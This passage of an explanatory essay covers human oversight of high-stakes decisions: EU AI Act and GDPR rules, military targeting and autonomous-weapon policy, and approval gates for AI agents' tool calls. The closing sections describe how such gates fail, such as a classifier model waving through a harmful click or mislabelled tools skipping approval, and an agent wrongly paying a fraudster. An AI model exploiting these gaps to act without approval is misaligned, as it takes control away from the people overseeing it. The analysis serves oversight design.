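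Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed endangers people's health, safety or rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must immediately report any serious incident they identify. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers must also tell people if an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

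That notice helps people challenge errors, because someone who knows that software played a part in a refusal has a reason to ask about it. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other laws set a different rule. A claimant who discovers an underpayment in the seventh month may still be able to recover the money, but the evidence may be gone. Deployers should keep the logs for at least the time allowed for an appeal.

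Article 26 also requires police who search recorded footage for a suspect to get authorisation from a judge or a similar authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. The first identification of a possible suspect based on verifiable facts is exempt. Police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match.

### An older rule with one threshold

EU law regulated automated decisions before the AI Act. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The refusal of an online loan application is a standard example.

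Article 22 starts from a requirement for human involvement before a decision is made, with exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Human review therefore often happens after the decision, at the request of the person affected.

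The article sets a single threshold instead of tiers. A decision above it gets the same basic protection however long its effects last, and reversibility is not a separate criterion.

The GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sold scores to lenders. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise neither company would have been responsible, since the lender had a human decision-maker and the agency didn't formally decide anything.

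A Dutch appeal court took a similarly practical view the same year, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court wasn't satisfied that their role was much more than symbolic.

These rulings make it harder to satisfy Article 22 with just a signature than to satisfy Canada's rule for Levels III and IV, which still counts an officer who accepts every recommendation unread as the decision-maker. But a court examines the quality of human involvement only after someone has been refused a loan or lost their work, and only if that person sues or complains.

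### What changed in 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

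The delay covers Articles 14 and 26, so neither yet binds anyone. GDPR Article 22 continues to apply.

Many systems will remain exempt after these dates. If a provider lawfully sells one unit before the relevant deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A recruitment program first sold in November 2027 could therefore be exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

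The original Act gave older systems a grace period. The amendment moved the cut-off date and confirmed that a system qualifies if one unit was on the market before then. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint statement by a network of digital rights groups and eight other organisations, warns that this encourages companies to sell systems before the deadline. CMS describes the same provision to businesses as a "strategically valuable opportunity".

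The amendment left the four levels and the wording of Article 14 unchanged, as well as the reversibility criterion in Article 7. Several changes at the edges affect which systems face the oversight rules, and how easily outsiders can check:

- Providers that use the Article 6(3) exception must still register, but the public entry no longer has to give their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system.
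- AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that shortens waiting times for a lift is exempt only if a fault can't hurt passengers.
- Machinery has moved out of the Act's main high-risk rules. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machinery, to apply by August 2028.
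- Organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas the original text required them to ensure a sufficient level of it as far as they could.

The technical standards are late too. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 21, 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The human oversight standard is among those unfinished, so providers have no agreed technical account of what "commensurate" oversight requires.

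The Commission was supposed to issue guidelines on classification by February 2026 but published only a draft in May. The newsletter issue *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (EU AI Regulation Decoded, 2026) reported that the final version was due by the end of the year. The draft isn't binding, but the newsletter predicted that it would influence how national authorities interpret Article 6.

### The dispute over the amendment

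EDRi and its partners urged the European Parliament to reject the amendment. They argue that lawmakers weakened safeguards before anyone had tested them, and that people will go longer without full protection from AI in hiring, policing and public services. They say that if missing standards and guidance were the problem, the Commission should have supplied them instead of reopening the law.

In the amendment's preamble, the legislators defend the delay by arguing that companies would have faced much higher costs than expected without standards or functioning national authorities. They also say the changes don't reduce the level of protection. CMS also thinks the original deadlines would have placed disproportionate demands on companies.

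The case for some delay is strong, since a provider can't easily show that its oversight is adequate when the authority that should judge it doesn't exist yet. The case for the grace period is weaker, because missing standards explain why a company can't comply in 2026, but not why it should be able to sell the same unchanged product in 2030, when the standards will probably be available.

EDRi is also persuasive about the public register. The legislators justify the shorter entry as a way to cut costs, but a provider must still write the full assessment and keep it ready for the authorities, so leaving the reasons out of the database saves little work. Without the reasons, outsiders can't check them for mistakes, as they can with Canada's published assessments. A short public summary could leave out technical details that companies may have a legitimate interest in keeping secret.

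EDRi criticises the machinery change, arguing that machinery law isn't designed for problems such as biased systems or the monitoring of workers. The amendment requires the Commission to carry over the relevant high-risk requirements, including those on human oversight, so the protection could turn out much the same. That won't be clear until the Commission has written the rules. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that civil society groups were still pressing EU leaders to support full enforcement.

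### An agent that sends emails and makes payments

AI agents challenge the Act's approach because one agent can take many kinds of action. The Act has no special category for them. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an agent's legal treatment depends on the field it works in, the kinds of external action it takes, and whose rights those actions affect.

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to answer suppliers' emails and pay their invoices. Article 5 doesn't ban this, and the agent isn't high-risk, because it isn't part of a regulated product and paying invoices isn't on the Annex III list. Article 14 therefore doesn't apply. The provider still has to make sure that people who deal with the agent know it is AI, and privacy law still protects any personal data in the emails.

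The agent could now pay €200,000 to a fraudster who has sent a convincing invoice, or email one supplier's confidential prices to a competitor, and the AI Act does not require anyone to approve either action. An instant euro transfer arrives within ten seconds, and the fraudster can move the money on before anyone notices. Nobody can take back the email.

This result is defensible because the Act exists mainly to protect people's health, safety and rights, and the wholesaler has its own reasons to protect its money. It can set a payment limit or require approval without a law. The argument is weaker for the supplier, who didn't choose the agent and bears the loss if its prices leak.

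If the wholesaler also asks the agent to rank job applicants and email the unsuccessful ones, that use is high-risk. CMS points out that a company that builds such an agent from a general-purpose tool may itself become the provider and take on the provider's duties. The wholesaler couldn't rely on the Article 6(3) exception, because ranking applicants is profiling. Once the rules apply, it would need oversight proportionate to the risk.

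The wholesaler might propose that a manager read the agent's log every evening. This after-the-fact review would suit some of the agent's actions. If the agent schedules an interview at a bad time, the manager can move it. But if it wrongly rejects a good candidate at 9 a.m., the candidate may have accepted another job by the time the manager can apologise. Nightly review is too late for such a rejection, and the stop button that Article 14 mentions would only prevent further ones, so the agent should hold rejection emails until the manager has approved them.

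Rejecting an applicant usually affects that person significantly, so GDPR Article 22 also requires a person to have a real part in the decision, unless an exception applies. The manager would have to look at the applications rather than just press "send all".

The AI Act categorizes an agent by the purpose of its work, although the right kind of oversight depends on the action the agent is taking. Nannini and colleagues argue that a standard on human oversight would have to address the gap that opens when an agent takes several steps by itself. They found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

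Nannini and colleagues also conclude that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts while they run and nobody can trace how. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial change that the provider didn't plan for. If the drift can't be traced, the provider can't show that the system in use is still the one it assessed.

Their main advice to providers is to list all of the agent's outside actions, the data and systems it uses, and the people it affects. The wholesaler could add to that list the harm each action would do if it were a mistake and how someone could undo it. The company would then have grounds for letting the agent reschedule interviews alone while requiring approval for rejections and large payments, a distinction that neither Annex III nor Article 14 makes.

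## Military force and rules of engagement

The EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so the main limits on military AI are the law of war and armed forces' own orders. Almost every decision to use lethal force is irreversible, so military rules sort these decisions mostly by how many people a strike may harm, what it would hit and how much time there is to decide.

Rules of engagement are orders that set when, where and against whom troops may use force, and whose permission they need. They can be stricter than the law of war but can't allow anything it forbids. That law's principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A more valuable target can therefore justify more civilian harm. An attack that kills several civilians may be lawful if the target is an army's headquarters, but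 may be unlawful if the target is a single truck.

### How the United States estimates civilian harm

American planners predict civilian harm using collateral damage estimation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) sets out five levels of analysis. A later version is classified, according to Defense Daily, but the military still teaches the method. An August course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) includes a worksheet for estimating casualties.

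Suppose an armed group runs a radio relay from a small building 60 metres from an apartment house. The table applies a simplified version of the five levels to this target.

| Level | What planners ask | What they find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is this the right target, is it lawful, and is anything protected nearby? | It is the relay, but there is an apartment house next to it |
| 2 | Could this general class of weapon damage a civilian building? | Yes, most guided bombs could |
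| 3 | Could the particular weapon they have chosen? | Yes, even the smallest suitable bomb |
| 4 | Would another fuse, angle or aim point avoid the damage? | A delayed fuse helps, but a quarter of the apartment house is still in danger |
| 5 | How many civilian casualties should they expect? | 5 at night, 1.5 by day |

Planners go to the next level only if the current one leaves civilians at risk. The last row is based on the assumptions that 40 people are in the apartment house at night and 12 by day, and that the blast would kill or injure half of those in the endangered quarter. That gives 40 × ¼ × ½ = 5 casualties at night and 12 × ¼ × ½ = 1.5 by day.

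If the rules of engagement let the local commander approve strikes with up to 2 expected civilian casualties, the commander can order a daytime strike but needs a superior's permission to strike at night. The commander must still judge whether 1.5 expected casualties are excessive for a radio relay.

Now suppose the group's leader sleeps beside the relay and leaves before dawn. The expected harm at night is still 5, but the target is worth much more, so the superior may accept that harm. The superior may also catch a mistake, but unlike most of the reviews in the earlier cases, this one's main purpose is to have someone more senior decide whether the harm is worth accepting and be answerable for it.

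The casualty estimate determines who must approve a strike, so an estimate that is too low can leave the decision at too junior a level. If displaced families have moved into the apartment house and 40 people are there by day too, a daytime strike would cause about 5 casualties. Planners who don't know this will still estimate 1.5, and nobody senior will review the case. As with Canada's questionnaire, the scoring mistake removes the safeguard that might have caught it. The 2009 method also leaves out unknown passers-by and secondary explosions, such as those from stored ammunition.

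### The casualty cut-off

For years the American military used a threshold called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, or NCV. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes it as the number of civilian casualties an operation can cause without approval from senior leaders.

The cut-off for expected civilian deaths varied widely. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the defense secretary had to approve any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. In Afghanistan the cut-off was later zero, according to a Los Angeles Times (2017) opinion piece. It was also zero for the coalition's early strikes against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, but by April 2016 the United States had begun to accept more civilian casualties there, Military Times (2016) reported. According to PBS, that campaign was not subject to President Obama's 2013 requirement of "near-certainty"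 that strikes on terrorists would kill no civilians.

The Los Angeles Times piece gives political reasons for the difference. Civilian deaths in Afghanistan damaged relations with the Afghan government, and the Pentagon saw ISIS as a greater threat. So an Afghan family and a Syrian family could get different protection from the same air force, although the harm to each would be equally severe and permanent.

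A low cut-off doesn't guarantee few civilian deaths. In 2015 a coalition aircraft attacked an ISIS checkpoint near Hatra in Iraq and killed at least four civilians, although the cut-off was zero. Requiring senior approval may not stop many strikes either. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than 50 strikes above the cut-off of 30 during the invasion of Iraq, and that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had approved them all. Commanders may have held back weaker proposals because they knew Rumsfeld would see them, so this record doesn't prove that requiring his approval was useless.

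The cut-off also applied to each strike separately. A commander with a limit of 2 could order 100 strikes with 2 expected casualties each, for 200 expected casualties in total, without asking anyone. A cap on the total, like the budgets that some researchers propose for irreversible actions by AI systems, would prevent this.

The Pentagon removed the casualty cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018, a change that got little attention, according to Defense Daily. Planners still estimate casualties, and each operation's rules determine who must approve a strike, but the public can rarely see how many expected casualties would require higher approval.

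### Three kinds of weapon

Collateral damage estimation applies whether a person or a computer aims the weapon. A separate policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that do some of their own aiming. Its latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies them by whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

| Category | Who selects the target | Example |
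|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects a target or a specific group of targets, and the weapon attacks only those | A missile that homes in on a tank the operator has chosen |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can step in and stop it | A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles |
| Other autonomous | The weapon, with no further action by an operator | A drone that searches an area for enemy radars and attacks them |

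People approve a semi-autonomous weapon's actions in advance and supervise an operator-supervised weapon live. For other autonomous weapons, they set limits before launch. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator.

Designers must build all three kinds so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means judgment about broader decisions, such as how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require a person to control it by hand. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon to a stretch of open sea for two hours could meet the standard without seeing the ship it sinks.

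The directive requires some safeguards, namely controls, security and testing, to match the potential consequences of an unintended attack. A weapon that could sink a ferry therefore needs more testing than one that could wreck a parked truck. The directive doesn't treat reversibility as a separate factor.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops can use them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Among other things, they check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and has had a legal review.

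Approval covers the weapon and its intended use. If a service substantially changes the software, the targets or the places where it will use the weapon, the weapon may need a new review. Utah's pilot for prescription software has no reported rule of this kind.

Four groups are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or other crewed platforms against urgent or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment
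- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, and fire only at equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a jammer that disables a drone's electronics

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need if any of the four reviewing officials requests it. A waiver doesn't lift the directive's basic requirement for human judgment or the duty to obey the law of war. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of every waiver.

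### Why defending a ship gets lighter treatment

An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres per second that appears 24 kilometres away will arrive in 80 seconds. If ten arrive together, an operator has eight seconds for each. Requiring approval for every shot could get the crew killed, and their deaths would be as permanent as those of anyone the ship hit by mistake. The bank with the suspicious payments faced the same problem, but it could freeze an account and unfreeze it later, while a ship's captain has no such reversible option.

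Several other features make the lighter treatment reasonable. The weapon protects a known place, an operator can switch it off, and it usually fires at missiles, which carry no people. But "equipment" includes crewed aircraft, so the exemption covers weapons that can kill people, including people on the same side.

The case for exempting weapons from senior review is weaker when they protect drones. Losing a drone costs money, yet the exemption requires an attack to be urgent only if it is on a crewed ship or base. A weapon whose design had no senior review could therefore shoot down a crewed aircraft to save a drone. The Pentagon could fix this by limiting the exemption for drone defense to weapons that target only uncrewed attackers.

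### The Patriot shootdowns

The American Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 23 it hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On April 2 it hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like Patriot's. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry published in 2004 found that the software's criteria were too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of just the ones Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification signal probably wasn't working. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

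The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have kept the choice to fire open while more information arrived, though a crew that thinks a missile is coming has good reason not to wait. Their battery lacked a working link to the wider air defence network, which might have given them evidence from beyond their own radar.

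In the second case, the software misidentified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the original directive, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, thinking that someone would still have to approve the shot. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record. The system had made 11 engagements. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable, and two were against friendly aircraft. The board pointed out that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so Patriot units had millions of chances to misidentify one, and even a very rare fault could kill somebody. It found that the largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack,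 which the crews did not face, and recommended more operator involvement.

Patriot could probably still qualify for the exemption when it defends a base, and its success against missiles is a good argument for that. But requiring a person to approve shots at aircraft while letting the software fire at missiles wouldn't have saved these pilots, because the software misidentified both aircraft as missiles. Narrower criteria and a second source of information would have helped more than another person looking at the same screen.

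The shootdowns also complicate the common view that autonomy is safer in the air than on the ground, because the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft and Patriot misidentified two of them. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse a sensor, but not in ground combat. The argument is strong for ground combat, where a soldier has to judge from context whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding or planting a bomb.

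Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, describes authorising an attack in 2009 after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. The attack hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions in the evidence might have helped, but he still wants a person to make the decision. The episode supports using AI to flag contradictions better than it supports leaving the decision to a person, since Ramos had no more reason to doubt the evidence than the Patriot crew did.

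### The reports on Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* into Lavender, a system that Israel's army used in Gaza. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender gave people there a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, and marked up to 37,000 people as suspects.

According to the officers, the army approved the use of Lavender's lists early in the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in these roles. The software sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, or people who shared a militant's name or used a militant's old phone.

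If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 would have been wrong. The army didn't attack everyone on the list, so this isn't a count of deaths. Checking a target's sex would have caught only the women among them. A police officer or a man with a militant's old phone would have passed the check. The reviewer would have had almost no chance of catching most of these errors, whatever the experiments on automation bias show about reviewers with more time.

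The officers also said the army accepted more civilian deaths when the target was more senior. In the first weeks, they said, the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. The figure for junior militants changed over time and was sometimes lower. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order on October 7, 2023, let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, which supports this part of the officers' account.

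The army denied the central claim, saying it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules. It later acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after October 7, but said its forces had followed the law.

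The denial and the reports conflict less than they seem to, because an army can require an independent check while some of its officers spend 20 seconds on it. The 20 seconds and the 10% both come from a few officers' memories, and outsiders can't verify them. Practice may also have varied between units. But if the officers are right, the arrangement formally satisfied a rule requiring prior approval while the software made most of the decision.

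A system like this would probably not need senior review under the American directive. A person still selects the target, and software that suggests targets to an operator can be part of a semi-autonomous weapon or may not count as a weapon. American forces are also using more software of this kind. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that allows AI a larger role in choosing targets, according to internal documents seen by Bloomberg and described in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026).

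### How much judgment is appropriate

Human Rights Watch criticises the directive for not explaining what an "appropriate" level of human judgment is or who decides. It also objects that the directive bans no weapon outright. The directive allows even autonomous weapons that target people if senior officials approve them, and in urgent cases the deputy secretary can waive their review. Human Rights Watch wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and wants rules to keep all others under such control.

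The US government defends the vagueness as deliberate. A 2018 government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every weapon, battlefield or function. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 revision, confirmed to Breaking Defense that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon.

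The United States correctly argues that one fixed level of oversight wouldn't work, because the time available for a decision runs from seconds on a ship under attack to weeks for a planned strike on a building. But a flexible standard is of little use if outsiders can't see how officials apply it. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, and the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it couldn't discuss the review of any particular weapon. Congress has since required an annual report on the approval and use of lethal autonomous weapons, through 2029.

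The full 2023 definition of an "unintended engagement" includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage. This makes another of Human Rights Watch's criticisms less convincing, namely its warning that the definition may cover only attacks on the wrong target and leave out unintended harm to civilians nearby.

### Attempts to update the definitions

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3 and review it every year, but the department doesn't appear to have published a new text. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's outcomes and take corrective action. That standard works for a program that orders spare parts, but after a lethal strike, corrective action can only protect later targets.

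Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* proposes a narrower fix. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular tank formation. Suppose a commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones search the area and attack tanks one by one, it is unclear whether the commander or the drones selected those tanks. The answer matters because autonomous weapons, unlike semi-autonomous ones, normally need senior review.

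The same weapon can also be in either category, depending on how troops use it. Just Security gives the example of Altius, a drone that can find and track targets by itself. Its maker has said that an operator makes the final decision to attack, but the software could make that decision if the military changed its policy.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, picks targets and assigns weapons to them should itself count as an autonomous weapon once it can do this without an operator. Otherwise, the Pentagon would review the drone but not the software that selects its targets. This definition would bring a fully automated version of Lavender under senior review, but not the reported version, in which a person approved each target, however briefly.

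In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would require commanders and operators to have "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had proposed such a provision. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected its targets.

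The draft bill would make "appropriate" more concrete without requiring prior approval for any conventional weapon. Its most useful addition may be a database of failures and near misses, because the Pentagon could use it to learn how often operators catch a weapon's mistakes. But the bill would make a testing office responsible for checking performance, and the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

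The military is preparing to use many more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on December 2 that the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems to begin operating by October 1, 2027.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company that supplies AI can also set limits on its use. In early 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March the Pentagon responded with coercive measures that the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented.

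Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for weapons without human involvement, but objected to a contractor restricting lawful military operations.

"Any lawful use" is a looser limit than Anthropic's. Neither American law nor the directive bans fully autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon could promise to obey the law and still build them. The Pentagon also has a serious argument that elected leaders, unlike companies, answer to voters for how the military uses force, and that troops could die if a supplier switched off a system during an operation.

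The June memorandum supported the Pentagon's position. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the new policy. This makes the directive's wording more important, because a supplier's own limits are less likely to provide a second safeguard.

### Talks at the United Nations

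Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. About 30 countries support a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Human Rights Watch counts more than 70 that consider a new treaty necessary. The United States has opposed binding rules and prefers voluntary commitments. Because these talks work by consensus, a few governments can block an agreement that most others support.

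In 2023 the UN set a goal of concluding a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026. Just Security wrote in July that the talks hadn't achieved their main goals, partly because countries still disagree about how to define these weapons. Some existing weapons are hard to classify. Israel's Harpy drone, which finds and destroys enemy radars, has arguably met the American definition of an autonomous weapon since the early 1990s.

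### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have found it easier to agree on nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

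The rule that a human must decide whether to launch nuclear weapons is the clearest rule in military policy that rests on irreversibility. It sets no casualty figure below which a machine may decide, has no exemption for defence, and doesn't depend on how accurate the machine is. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people and provoke a retaliation that kills many more. Nobody can estimate an error rate from past nuclear exchanges either, because there is no record of any, so Sunstein's precautions against catastrophe apply here instead of the cost formula.

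The main argument against human oversight here is again that it causes delay. A president might have only minutes to respond to an attack, and an enemy who could kill the leadership first might hope to escape retaliation. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter for this situation, but even Perimeter reportedly left the final launch decision to officers in a bunker.

The US commitment to keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions has a weaker basis in law than in public statements. The defense act for fiscal year 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision, but it attached no penalty. A framework issued with Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security forbade agencies from using AI to remove humans from these decisions. Trump's June memorandum rescinded Biden's and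 its associated guidance, and the new memorandum's public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

The Senate committee's draft would turn the 2022 commitment into a legal ban on using AI or autonomous systems for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The ban is narrower than the commitment, which also covers the steps that inform the president. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

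The information that reaches the decision-maker matters as much as who decides. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. If software had combined the satellite and radar data into a single warning, Petrov would have had less reason to doubt it.

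## Approval systems for AI agents

An AI agent acts by making tool calls. The model writes a structured request, such as an instruction to delete a named file, and the software around the model, which developers call a harness, carries it out. Because the harness runs each call, it can hold a dangerous one and ask a person to approve it first. The EU AI Act rarely requires this approval, and in most products the developer decides which calls need it.

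### Sorting a tool call before it runs

*Magentic-UI*, a research prototype from Microsoft, uses the three labels described earlier: never, always or maybe irreversible. Its action guard checks the label before an action runs.

Suppose a user asks the agent to apply for a travel grant. The agent scrolls down the page to read the rules, and the guard lets it do so at once.

When the agent tries to upload the user's budget, the guard asks the user to approve or refuse. It does this for every upload, whether the file is a public brochure or a passport scan.

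Finally, the agent tries to click a button. A click can have almost any effect, so the guard refers it to a second language model. That model should allow a click on "Next page" but refer a click on "Submit application" to the user.

Fixed labels are predictable and take little compute, and the second model covers the many buttons that no developer could list. But the safety of clicks depends on how accurately that model classifies them. If a button marked "Continue" also charges the user's card, and the model classifies it as harmless, the system won't ask the user to approve the click.

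The user must also accept the agent's plan before it starts the task, and can list the websites it may visit without asking.

### Five classes for 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi's software sorts tool calls by looking up each tool in a register, without using a second model. The register lists each tool under one of their five reversibility classes. It covers 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to other software.

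| Class | Tools | Share | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 333 | 62.1% | Act alone |
| Restorable | 31 | 5.8% | Act, then notify the user |
| Compensable | 18 | 3.4% | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
| Hard to recover | 39 | 7.3% | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | 115 | 21.5% | Never act alone |

Most of the tools change nothing, but more than half of the rest make irreversible changes. The software treats an unknown tool as irreversible unless a trusted source has labeled it.

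MCP already lets a tool's maker attach such labels, called hints, which indicate whether the tool only reads, whether it can destroy data and whether it reaches outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints for 481 tools into their own classes and compared them with the register. The two differed for 118 tools, about one in four. The hints gave 85 of these a more severe class than the register did, and 33 a milder one. They could never match the register on a compensable tool, because no hint indicates that a further step would make up for the action.

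For 61 tools, whether the user gets a prompt would depend on whether the system followed the hints or the register. Following the hints would let 20 of these tools run without the approval the register requires, and would hold the other 41 for approval the register doesn't require.

Waghmare and Sufi drafted their register of tools with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed 150 entries, 148 tools received a new rating, and only 75 of those ratings matched the register. Sufi gave 67 tools a more severe class and six a milder one. This disagreement doesn't establish which labels are right, and the check itself is weak because 139 of the new ratings were AI suggestions that Sufi approved in batches.

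### Why one tool can belong in several classes

The effect of a tool call depends partly on its arguments, the details that the agent fills in. A file-editing tool overwrites the file unless the call turns on preview mode, which only displays the proposed change. A database tool may look up a customer's record in one call and delete it in the next.

The register handles this with rules that lower a tool's class when the arguments match a form known to be harmless. These rules have to be narrow because a database command that starts with "SELECT" normally only reads data, but it can also call a function that changes data.

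A call's class also depends on whether someone saved a copy beforehand. If an organisation relies on a saved copy to undo a file edit, the software requires confirmation that the copy exists before the edit runs. If copying fails, the edit returns to its more severe class. Restoring the copy does not reverse an email or payment that the edit triggered.

An undo command may also stop working once somebody else has made a change. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with Git, a program that records successive versions of a project. The agent recorded a change, a colleague recorded another, and the researchers then ran the documented undo. It removed the colleague's change from the record and left the agent's in place, because the command removes whatever came last. When the researchers added a check that the agent's change was still the latest, the undo didn't run and the colleague's work survived,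 but a person would still have had to remove the agent's mistake.

### Testing the gate on recorded attacks

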